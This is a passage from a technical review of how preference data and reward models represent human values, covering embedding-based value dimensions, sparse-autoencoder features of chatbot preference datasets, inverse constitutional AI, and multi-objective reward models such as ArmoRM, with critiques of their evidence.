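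Wojtowicz and colleagues used language-model embeddings, which represent a text as a list of 4,096 numbers. A single-score model can give each number a weight, but countless sets of 4,096 weights would fit 20 choices perfectly. Suppose a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. An observer would guess that the student likes small classes, not names near the start of the alphabet, although the choice fits both explanations. A model that starts from the embedding has nothing built in that favours the class-size explanation.

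Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, worked out how much easier the problem is when few features matter. In general, the number of choices needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the number of features, d. If only k of them matter, but nobody knows which, it grows with k × ln(d/k). For d = 4,096 and k = 10, that is about 60 instead of 4,096, and if a researcher knows the ten in advance, it is only 10. (These figures show how the requirement grows, not how many choices are enough.)

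When the features are known, a model can learn a lot about a person's preferences from 20 choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a small neural network trained on 20 examples of a person's choices predicted that person's decisions with 82% accuracy. Language models given the same examples in a prompt hardly improved.

### Dilemmas written by a language model

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) presents 1,360 moral dilemmas from daily life, written by GPT-4, each with two possible actions. In one, a friend serves you a dinner they worked hard on but you dislike, and you can eat it out of respect for their care or refuse it out of honesty. To check that the dilemmas were realistic, Chiu and colleagues took 30 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and found the three most similar dilemmas for each. They judged about half of these to be a real match.

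Chiu and colleagues meant the dilemmas to have no clear right answer. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) reports labels from three annotators for 100 adapted versions. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which option was better for the person described (0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers used a majority vote to settle the separate question of which action to choose.

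Chiu and colleagues wrote the dilemmas to test language models, so Wojtowicz and colleagues had to collect human choices themselves, using 300 of the actions.

### From reasons to directions

GPT-4 had already labelled the dilemmas with 301 values, but Wojtowicz and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any kind of choice. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw 100 pairs of actions, some similar and some very different.
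2. For each pair, a language model lists five reasons why somebody might choose one action and five for the other. The prompt asks for general preferences that would apply to many choices.
3. The model merges these 1,000 reasons into about 50 themes and condenses the themes into named dimensions. The researchers kept the ten along which the actions' embeddings varied most.
4. The model compares pairs of actions on each dimension, for example on which is more private. It judges every pair twice, in both orders, and the researchers discard inconsistent verdicts. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the verdicts into a score for each action.
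5. For each dimension, a regression finds the 4,096 weights that best reproduce those scores from the embeddings. These weights are the dimension's direction, and they can rate an action that the language model never judged.

The ten dimensions are moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and preference for structure. Each person's model has one weight per dimension and combines the ratings in the fixed weighted sum from earlier. For example, someone might have a weight of 2 on moral integrity, 1 on privacy and 0 on everything else. If option A rates 0.5 higher than option B on integrity and 0.4 lower on privacy, A's weighted sum is higher by 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the model predicts a 65% chance that this person will choose A.

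### The gain over random directions

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and recruited 450 people online. Each person compared 20 pairs of actions and chose the one in each pair that was "more ethical or understandable". The researchers paired actions by the similarity of their embeddings, so the two actions may often have come from different dilemmas.

One group of 153 people only made choices. For each person, the researchers fitted the model to 19 of the 20 choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this until they had predicted all 20. The ten named dimensions correctly predicted 8.1 percentage points more choices than ten random directions did, or about 1.6 more out of 20.

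Even so, high accuracy is unlikely with so few choices. The researchers also simulated participants who did weigh two or three of the ten dimensions, with some noise. The named dimensions predicted 58.7% of the simulated choices, and the random directions predicted 52.2%.

In a parallel study, 449 people said which of two films they would rather watch. The ten dimensions, which included emotional depth, humour and action, did 6.8 points better than random directions. The benefit therefore extends beyond moral choices, and it seems to come from knowing roughly what people care about in each kind of choice.

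Random directions are also a very weak baseline. On average, ten of them capture about 0.24% (10/4,096) of the variation between embeddings, while the named dimensions capture 15.1%. The researchers used one random set for all participants, so an unlucky draw could have inflated the gain. They present the gain as an improvement over ordinary preference learning, but they didn't test a model closer to ordinary practice, which would use the whole embedding and penalise large weights.

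Principal components analysis is a better comparison. It finds the ten directions along which the embeddings vary most, without using reasons or names. These directions capture about 26% of the variation between actions. The named dimensions still predicted moral choices better, which suggests that the language model's reasons identified something relevant. On films, the two methods did about equally well, so the reasons made the model easier to interpret but no more accurate. Researchers can also find interpretable features without asking for reasons by searching the preference data directly, as in *What's in My Human Feedback?*.

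### Letting people correct the model

After each choice, the other two groups also gave feedback on statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity", which covered three dimensions on which the options differed strongly. One group could affirm or remove each statement, and the other could change the statement's level on a five-step scale from "downplay" to "prioritize".

The researchers averaged a person's feedback on each dimension to get a provisional weight, w̄ₖ. If the person saw four statements about moral integrity, each worth 1, and removed two of them, the provisional weight would be 0.5 before rescaling. The fitted weights, wₖ, then minimise

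L + (λ/2) Σ wₖ² + (μ/2) Σ (wₖ − w̄ₖ)²

L is the log loss on the person's choices, as in reward-model training. The second term keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards the person's feedback. A larger μ makes the fit depend more on what people say and less on what they chose.

Affirming or removing statements raised accuracy by 4.5 points over the same named dimensions without feedback, and the five-step scale raised it by 2.3 points. For these figures, the researchers chose λ and μ using other participants' data. With the values they had used during the experiment, the gains were 1.8 and 1.1 points, and the gain from the five-step scale was not statistically significant.

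Feedback helped most after the first few choices and less as more choices came in. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) similarly found, in tests with perfectly accurate answers, that asking about features as well as choices made learning faster, especially when only a few features mattered.

Some of the 4.5-point gain may not be real. The statements depend on which option the person has just chosen, so affirming one partly reveals the choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues say they averaged the feedback over all the choices where a dimension appeared, but don't say whether they left out feedback on the choice they were predicting. Any such leak is probably small, because affirming statements about films made no real difference to accuracy (−0.7 points).

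### What the ten dimensions leave out

Each person's model is still a single score, because each direction is a set of weights on the embedding and so is a weighted sum of ten directions. An ordinary linear reward model could learn the same weights, and with enough choices it might do better, because it could also use the 85% of the variation that the ten directions don't capture. Much of that variation may be about topic or wording, so the dimensions could explain more than 15% of people's choices. The experiment is therefore evidence that named considerations help a model learn from few choices, but it isn't evidence that a single score can't explain people's choices.

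The dimensions may also be a poor match for duties. Informality, efficiency and creativity aren't duties, and no dimension covers helping people or not harming them, which were central to Ross's list. In the dinner dilemma, honesty falls under moral integrity, but the closest dimension to care for a friend is social harmony, which is about group cohesion and social norms. The researchers chose the dimensions by how much the embeddings varied along them, and this method could miss a duty that matters a great deal to people but varies little in a set of 300 actions.

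Moral integrity has the opposite problem, because it covers too much. The language model described actions high in integrity as ones that "align closely with personal ethics, honesty, and moral consistency". Participants had to say which action was more ethical, so scoring actions on this dimension comes close to asking a language model for the answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues report how much the embeddings vary along each dimension, but not how much each one contributes to the predictions. A model that used only moral integrity might have achieved much of the gain.

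They also did not compare the personal models with a single model shared by everyone. If nearly all participants prefer honest actions, a shared model could learn this from thousands of choices and might predict better than a personal one fitted to 19 choices. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and Abeliuk (2018) had already proposed a compromise in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. Their model estimates a person's weights on abstract moral dimensions together with the group's, so it can rely on the group's weights where the person's own choices provide little information.

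Everyone, including the group that only made choices, also began with five practice rounds. In each round, participants were given a dimension, picked which of two actions had more of it and learned whether they were right. This could have led them to think in terms of the researchers' dimensions when making their own choices.

Participants had to pick an action even when they were torn. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of choosing between saving 1,000 people and saving one's own mother, where a forced answer may be arbitrary. Some priorities also concern the whole pattern of decisions. Someone who doesn't want harm to fall mostly on one group can't judge a single case without knowing what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si prove that single-score models such as Bradley-Terry are the special case where neither problem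 arises. In their simulations, learning people's preferences took considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision.

### Whether to trust people's stated reasons

At the end, participants who had given feedback preferred a profile of their values that used it to one that didn't, and this preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas. Yet with the settings used for those film profiles, feedback had improved predictions by only 0.1 points in one group and 0.5 in the other, and neither gain was statistically significant. People may have liked the profiles because they recognised their own answers in them, so their approval is poor evidence that a model has found the real reasons for their choices.

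People can sometimes report their reasons well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then asked how much weight they had given each attribute. For homes, the average correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to a person's choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films it was 0.57. Other people who saw the same choices guessed the weights less accurately, so participants weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had picked. But the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which probably helped.

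A model that weighs all the attributes fitted best for only 40% of the participants. Simpler rules, such as choosing by a single attribute, fitted the rest better. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found an average correlation of only 0.39 between parents' importance ratings and their fitted weights. About 16% of their choices would have differed if they had followed their stated weights.

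The reasons people give for a single choice between chatbot answers may be even less reliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two answers and then justify their choice. In 200 cases, the page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly calls Lucifer a planet.

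Morris's participants had a list of attributes and could look back on 100 choices, while Wu's had to explain a single choice between unfamiliar texts. The feedback in the dilemma study falls somewhere in between. Participants used a fixed list of dimensions, but they gave feedback on one choice at a time and could simply accept an answer the model had already suggested.

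## Seven chatbot preference datasets broken down into features

The ten dimensions in the dilemma study came from reasons that a language model thought people might have. Researchers can also search for considerations in the data that developers use to train chatbots. For *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues did this with seven datasets:

- LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a request to two chatbots and vote for the better answer
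- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data
- PRISM, in which 1,396 people discussed values and controversial topics with 21 language models
- Community Alignment, whose annotators had the same instructions as PRISM's but chose between answers from one model, which the researchers had prompted to express diverse values
- Reddit comments, where the comment with more votes counts as preferred
- PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety
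- the Tulu 3 mixture, a training set that combines several sources

They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because they wanted to study matters of preference.

### From embeddings to named features

Movva and colleagues represented each answer by an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracted answer B's embedding from answer A's. The result contains much of the difference in meaning between the answers, but nobody can read it. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few active features and then rebuilds the input from them. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which applies the technique to recommendation systems, sets out the standard equations. Simplified and adapted to pairs of answers, they are:

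z = T(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Vz + b

Here x is the difference between the two embeddings, and W turns it into 32 features. T sets the weak features to zero, which leaves about four per pair. V then rebuilds the difference from those four, and training adjusts W, V and b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Because so few features describe each pair, each one tends to represent one difference that recurs across the dataset, such as one answer using lists and the other not. Movva and colleagues kept negative values, which the standard version sets to zero, so a feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.

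None of this uses the annotators' choices, and neither does the next step, naming the features. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described what set the answers apart. A second model then used only the description to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature if these judgments correlated significantly with its actual values. The average correlation was 0.33, higher than the 0.13 for features from principal components analysis but still low enough that a feature's name is only a rough guide to what it measures.

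The choices come in at the last step, a separate regression for each feature:

P(A over B) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here zⱼ is the value of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, included to hold length constant, and α allows for a general tendency to pick the first answer. The researchers rescaled zⱼ and ℓ to have a standard deviation of 1. If βⱼ is 0.5, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises an even chance to 62%.

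Movva and colleagues also express each effect as a change in win rate. For example, a change of −31 points for refusals means that answer A's win rate is 31 percentage points lower when A refuses more than when B does. Since the order of the answers is random, the answer that refuses more wins about 34.5% of the time and the other about 65.5%.

### Features against a reward model

To find out how much the features explain together, the researchers used all of them in one logistic regression. They compared it with a logistic regression on the full embeddings and with a single-score reward model of 3 billion parameters. The AUCs for five of the datasets were:

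| Dataset | Features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over chance and 84% of the gain from the full embeddings, which is a lot for about four active features per pair. But the reward model did better on every dataset, which counts against the claim that a list of considerations predicts choices better than a single score.

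Comparing the answers feature by feature had no visible advantage either. Because T removes weak features, the model counts only large differences, like the participants in the kidney interviews who dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time. Such a model can in principle produce circular choices, unlike the regression on the full embeddings, which is a plain weighted sum. The regression still predicted better on all five datasets.

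The gap is still weak evidence about how annotators think, because the models had different information. Two-thirds of the average gap (0.063 of 0.094) is between the reward model and the full embeddings, so it exists before any features are extracted. An embedding of an answer probably leaves out a good deal, including whether its claims are true. The reward model also uses the user's request, but the features don't, so each feature has the same weight in every conversation. On HH-RLHF, letting the effect of the embeddings vary with the request raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

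An older study of HH-RLHF came much closer to matching a reward model's accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of the data on 24 features they had picked themselves, such as which answer was more truthful, empathetic or concise. A logistic regression on these comparisons predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data had reached about 72%.

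GPT-4 had access to the whole conversation, which probably explains part of the improvement. Another part may come from features such as "better written" and "more relevant", because asking GPT-4 about these is close to asking it which answer is better. Each feature comparison recorded only which answer was ahead, so this model is a weighted version of counting duties. It could have represented circular choices too, but again it did no better than a single score. One of the strongest features was agreement with the user's beliefs, which influences annotators but is hardly a duty.

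Developers can also combine named features with a single score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that the score comes from features people can inspect. One feature responds to themes such as privacy, respect and responsible communication, and tends to be more active in the answers people prefer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds four measurements to the text embeddings in a single-score model of HH-RLHF: length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the request.

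### Harm, refusals and conflicting datasets

The features are more useful for finding out what a dataset rewards. Several of the largest effects concern moral matters:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
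| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| PRISM | declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |

In the LMArena comparisons where the refusal feature is strongest, one answer typically refuses a toxic request and the other complies, and visitors overwhelmingly choose the one that complies. HH-RLHF has the opposite pattern. Taken at face value, these results imply that LMArena's visitors give much less weight to harm than Anthropic's crowdworkers do.

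LMArena visitors usually wrote their own requests and wanted answers to them, while the crowdworkers behind the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF were looking for harmful answers. The penalty for going along with violent requests may therefore come mostly from Anthropic's instructions. To separate people's values from the instructions they were given, researchers would need the same people to do both tasks.

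Developers often train on several datasets at once, which can cancel out opposite preferences. In LMArena, the refusing answer wins about 34.5% of the time. In HH-RLHF, the answer that refuses a violent or illegal request wins about 57% of the time, 14 points more than the answer that goes along with it. If the two features measured exactly the same thing, refusals would win about 46% of the time in an equal mixture, and refusing would seem to hardly matter to anyone. A reward model could avoid this only if it could distinguish the two kinds of conversation from their text.

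The datasets' preferences also conflict on features other than safety. Movva and colleagues had a language model judge 12 general features on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the 12 features. A critical stance that stressed harms and bad consequences helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment.

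The sustainability result shows that a weight can be misleading. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. In the examples, users asked for help with things like an outfit for a formal event or a first website, and the losing answers included material on thrift shops and renewable-energy hosting. Annotators probably rejected these answers as irrelevant. A regression with one weight for sustainability can't distinguish this from a belief that the environment doesn't matter, and a reward model trained on the same data might also penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

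Annotators in PRISM disliked answers that took a definite stand on controversial topics, but they disliked even more the answers that declined to give any opinion. They preferred neutral answers that engaged with the question. Substantive information about abortion raised an answer's win rate by 11 points, and neutral discussion of religion raised it by 9.

### How many features are moral

The researchers list 160 named features across the seven datasets. By a generous count, about 20 are moral, including features about social justice, respect for authority, ethical argument and harmful content. Only about ten concern whether an answer contains harmful or sexual material or refuses to provide it. Most of the others describe format, tone, level of detail or subject matter. None of the 25 Reddit features is clearly moral.

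Few of the features are moral, but some of those have large effects. Refusing has the largest effect of any feature in LMArena, and three of the four largest effects in PKU-SafeRLHF concern help with harmful or unethical acts. Ross's duty of non-maleficence is therefore well represented. Beneficence may explain the general preference for concrete, relevant advice, although people could like such advice simply because it is useful to them. No feature concerns keeping promises or making up for a wrong.

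Honesty is nearly absent as well. The clearest example is an LMArena feature for answers containing a false claim that the model can generate images, which lowered the win rate by only 3 points. Annotators may still care about honesty, because the researchers had removed many questions with right and wrong answers, and they doubt that embeddings encode correctness. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 judge truthfulness directly and found that more truthful answers were more likely to win.

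A duty can also be missing from the features because the answers never differ on it. If both answers in every pair keep a user's secret, the choices can't show how much people care about confidentiality. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but PRISM's features mostly concern style and whether the answer engages with the question, while Community Alignment's concern content, such as tradition, luxury or community. This is probably because the researchers generated the answers differently.

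### Annotators' explanations and a test by relabelling

Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they preferred an answer, and Movva and colleagues used 5,000 of these explanations to check the features. For each pair, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four most active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. One annotator, for example, wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, which matched the feature for lists.

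If the four features match independently, these figures imply that a single active feature matches about 21% of explanations and an inactive one about 10%. The features pick up some of what people talk about. But the test ignored direction, so an annotator's praise for a discussion of AI would count as a match for a feature that represents not discussing AI. Active features are also the ones on which the two answers differ most, and people explaining a choice will naturally mention visible differences, whether or not those differences decided their choice.

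In a second test, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained new reward models. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% with no swaps to 46.2% with 1,000. Performance on the other questions, including maths and following instructions, stayed about the same.

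This is good evidence that the feature identifies choices that make a reward model unsafe. It is weaker evidence for the method as a whole, because a simple search for refusals might have found many of the same pairs. The swap made the reward model safer by replacing some of the choices of LMArena's visitors with the researchers' own judgment, so the model reflects the visitors' preferences less closely.

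The same swaps change which chatbots appear best. When the researchers recalculated LMArena's ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Choices compressed into written principles

Another approach summarises a dataset as a short list of rules. Anthropic had introduced a method called constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by written principles, known as a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this and derived the principles from the choices:

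1. A language model reads each pair, along with the annotator's choice, and proposes rules that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar rules by their embeddings.
3. It keeps one rule at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, deciding which answer the rule favours or whether it is irrelevant.
5. The algorithm ranks the rules by correct minus incorrect verdicts and keeps the best few.

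Findeis and colleagues derived principles from 65 pairs of answers in AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. To test the principles, they put them in GPT-4o's prompt and had it choose between the answers in 65 other pairs. GPT-4o matched 68.5% of the human choices with the principles and 72.6% without them. A small reward model that they tuned on the same 65 training pairs matched 69.2%, but it reads both answers together, so it isn't a pure single-score model.

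GPT-4o therefore predicted better when it judged each pair as a whole, much as Ross thought people judge a poem. It had probably already learned typical human preferences in training, so a list of principles could add little. The principles do carry information, because when the researchers reversed every choice in the data, GPT-4o matched 66.4% of the reversed choices with principles derived from them and only 26.9% without.

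The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF conflict. Findeis and colleagues derived separate lists of principles from 100 helpfulness choices and 100 harmlessness choices. Every harmlessness list included avoiding the promotion of illegal acts, while the helpfulness lists often focused on tone and keeping the user engaged. Neither kind of list worked well on the other half. Preferences also differed between datasets. A rule for choosing neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena.

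Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different lists of rules can fit a dataset equally well, and that a rule can match people's choices even if no one followed it. In several runs on AlpacaEval, the method produced rules favouring wordy or repetitive answers, though annotators probably did not have such rules in mind.

Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest features from each method on five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of the 50 sparse features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also did not capture the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena. But when they put both sets into one regression for PKU-SafeRLHF, eight principles and only four sparse features remained significant, so neither method is best on every dataset.

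The principles also have no weights, which was Rawls's complaint about Ross's duties. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing weights matter by applying the same principles in several ways. In one, a language model read the list and decided. In another, each relevant principle got one vote, which amounts to counting duties.

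The language model, which could weigh the principles in any way, and the vote, which just counted them, chose the same answer only 73.4% of the time. The language model matched 64.5% of human choices and the vote matched 60.7%. After the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles, agreement between the two methods rose to 78.4%, and the language model matched 65.5% of human choices and the vote 64.6%. The small remaining gap could mean that the weights matter little in these datasets, or that the language model is poor at finding the right ones.

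Language models apply even a single principle inconsistently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured. By a comparable measure, a model agreed with itself about 81% of the time. A duty-weighing model that relies on such judgments therefore partly reflects how one language model understands words like "respectful".

### Twenty-one categories of reasons

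In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for a small set of preferences that people share. They asked GPT-4o for the likely reasons behind each of 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons, which GPT-4o sorted into 230 groups. The researchers kept the 21 groups that appeared in at least 1% of the data. The most common were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

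According to the paper, the 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences, but that figure measures how much of what GPT-4o wrote falls into the categories. GPT-4o knew which answer had won before it gave its reasons, and the researchers didn't test whether the categories could predict the winner of a new pair, so the figure can't be compared with the 67% for sparse features.

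None of the categories concerns harm, fairness or rights, though accuracy is close to honesty, and helpfulness, which appears in 1.65% of choices, is close to beneficence. The categories are poor evidence that moral considerations are rare, because the prompt asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons. The sparse features from later LMArena data came from the answers themselves and did include refusals and sexual content.

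Vodrahalli and colleagues also showed 50 people pairs of answers, told them which one had won, and asked them to select the likely reasons from a list. Participants selected GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time, far more often than a random one, and "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. This shows that the reasons are plausible to people who already know the outcome. But Wu's participants found plausible reasons for answers they had rejected, so plausibility is a weak test of why the original visitors voted as they did.

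## Reward models with a separate score for each quality

The features in the chatbot datasets came from analysing choices people had already made. Developers can also build named qualities into a reward model from the start by collecting ratings as well as choices. For HelpSteer2, people rated about 20,000 chatbot answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback has about 240,000 rated answers, but GPT-4 produced its ratings.

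Ratings preserve some information that a developer loses by recording only which of two answers won. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that two answers rated 1 and 5 would then leave the same record as two rated 2 and 3.

### How ArmoRM combines nineteen ratings

Wang and colleagues used ratings to build ArmoRM, one of the best reward models of its time. They started from a language model with 8 billion parameters that several of them had already helped to train as an ordinary single-score reward model. They then added 19 outputs, one for each kind of rating in eight datasets, including honesty, safety, verbosity and the readability of code. Each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's embedding, and training makes this total as small as possible:

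Σₖ (qₖ − yₖ)²

Here qₖ is the model's output for quality k, and yₖ is the actual rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Most answers had ratings for only a few of the 19 qualities, so training ignores missing ratings.

A second, much smaller neural network, called a gating network, reads only the user's request and decides how much each quality counts. The final score is

R = Σₖ gₖ(qₖ − λₖv)

where gₖ is the weight the gating network gives to quality k, and v is the answer's predicted verbosity. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the ratings tended to rise with wordiness, so Wang and colleagues chose each λₖ to make the corrected rating uncorrelated with verbosity. They trained the gating network on about a million preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. It can learn to give safety a large weight when a request invites dangerous answers and a small one when the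 request is a maths problem. Both answers to a request get the same weights, so R is still a single score, as in the example of the neighbour's flat.

The model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, gives an example in which a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and the answer is a bare list of nine words, starting with "Nicely" and "Beautifully". On a scale from 0 to 4, human annotators gave this answer 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3, which is roughly the right order but slightly too low for every quality.

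After the verbosity correction, the three largest weights for this request were:

- 0.199 for the complexity of code
- −0.109 for verbosity
- 0.079 for following instructions

The answer's predicted verbosity is 0.36 on the model's internal scale, so it lowers the score by 0.36 × 0.109, or about 0.04. This makes sense as a penalty for wordiness. But the largest weight is for code complexity, which is irrelevant to choosing between two lists of synonyms. The gating network only has to predict which answer people chose, and many of the 19 ratings probably rise and fall together, so it can use one in place of another. The named ratings make the score easier to inspect, but their weights don't reliably show what annotators cared about.

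### Why ArmoRM beat its parent

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. It has four main categories and a fifth, made up of older preference test sets, which counts half as much. ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built from:

| Category | Single-score parent | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
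| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older preference test sets | 74.9 | 74.3 |

The overall gain has at least three possible explanations. The first is richer labels. ArmoRM learned from hundreds of thousands of ratings and a million pairs, including 80,000 pairs about steps in mathematical solutions, which probably helped with reasoning. The second is regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting the quirks of its training data. Forcing the score to be a combination of 19 ratings could have this effect. The third is that annotators weigh separate qualities, so a model with the same structure represents their judgment more accurately.

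Only the third explanation would support the duty-weighing view, and this comparison can't isolate it because the two models had different training data. The categories with the largest gains are also poor evidence of how people weigh competing considerations, because many of their pairs test whether a model can recognise correct code or an appropriate refusal. On the older preference sets, ArmoRM did slightly worse than its parent model.

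Later single-score models of the same size overtook ArmoRM. On the harder RewardBench 2, ArmoRM scores 66.5 and Skywork, a single-score model, scores 71.8.

### Training both kinds of output together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one language model with two kinds of output. One gives an overall score, r, and learns from preference pairs. The others predict ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two usual penalties:

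−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + Σₖ (qₖ − yₖ)²

The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. Both penalties here change the embedding that all the outputs use, whereas in ArmoRM the language model stayed fixed while the new outputs were trained.

Zhang and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for this design. One is a proof that m ≥ c·r − ε, where m is the average of the predicted ratings, r is the overall score, and c and ε are constants. A chatbot that earns a high overall score must therefore reach some minimum average quality. The proof assumes that ratings tend to rise with overall preference. It also assumes that embeddings can't be arbitrarily large, and that assumption alone ensures that some value of ε satisfies the inequality for any two scores. The guarantee is therefore useful only if ε is small. Even then, an answer with a higher overall score than another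 has a higher guaranteed minimum but may have a lower actual average.

The other argument is more convincing. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. The ratings add to the information that the pairs provide about the shared embedding, and the amount they add can't be negative. With enough data, each output should therefore have smaller errors than if it were trained alone. Smaller errors in the scores also limit the errors in predicted choices. The slope of σ is never more than ¼, so if the difference between two scores is wrong by 0.4, the predicted probability is wrong by at most 0.1.

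But this argument holds whether or not annotators weigh the qualities they rate, because it applies to any extra labels that correlate with overall preference, perhaps even word counts.

Zhang and colleagues compared each output with the same kind of output trained alone. They ran the test with two language models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. The larger dataset combined 400,000 pairs with UltraFeedback's ratings, and the smaller one combined 40,000 pairs with HelpSteer2's. The RewardBench scores, averaged over the four main categories, were:

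| Language model and data | Overall score, alone | Ratings, alone | Overall score, joint training | Average rating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, larger | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemma, smaller | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, larger | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, smaller | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

Training the overall score and the ratings together improved both every time, by 3.5 to 9.3 points for the overall score and 4.4 to 13.9 for the ratings. However, the joint model always had more data than a model trained on either one alone, so richer labels could explain the entire improvement.

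The last two columns give a fairer comparison of the two ways to score an answer, because both come from the same trained model. The overall score did better with Gemma, and the average rating did better with Mistral. If separate qualities reflected human judgment better, the average rating should have done better more consistently. Averaging is a crude way to combine qualities, though, because with HelpSteer2 it counts verbosity as much as correctness.

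### Inside and outside the training distribution

A reward model often does worse on conversations unlike those it learned from. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma on pairs from a collection named Unified-Feedback, together with HelpSteer2's ratings. They tested it on other pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two outside sets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which covers general conversation. They also tested a regularised single-score model, which learns to write answers as well as to score them and uses no ratings. The percentages of pairs each model ranked correctly were:

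| Training pairs | Test | Single score | Regularised single score | Joint model's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.0 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
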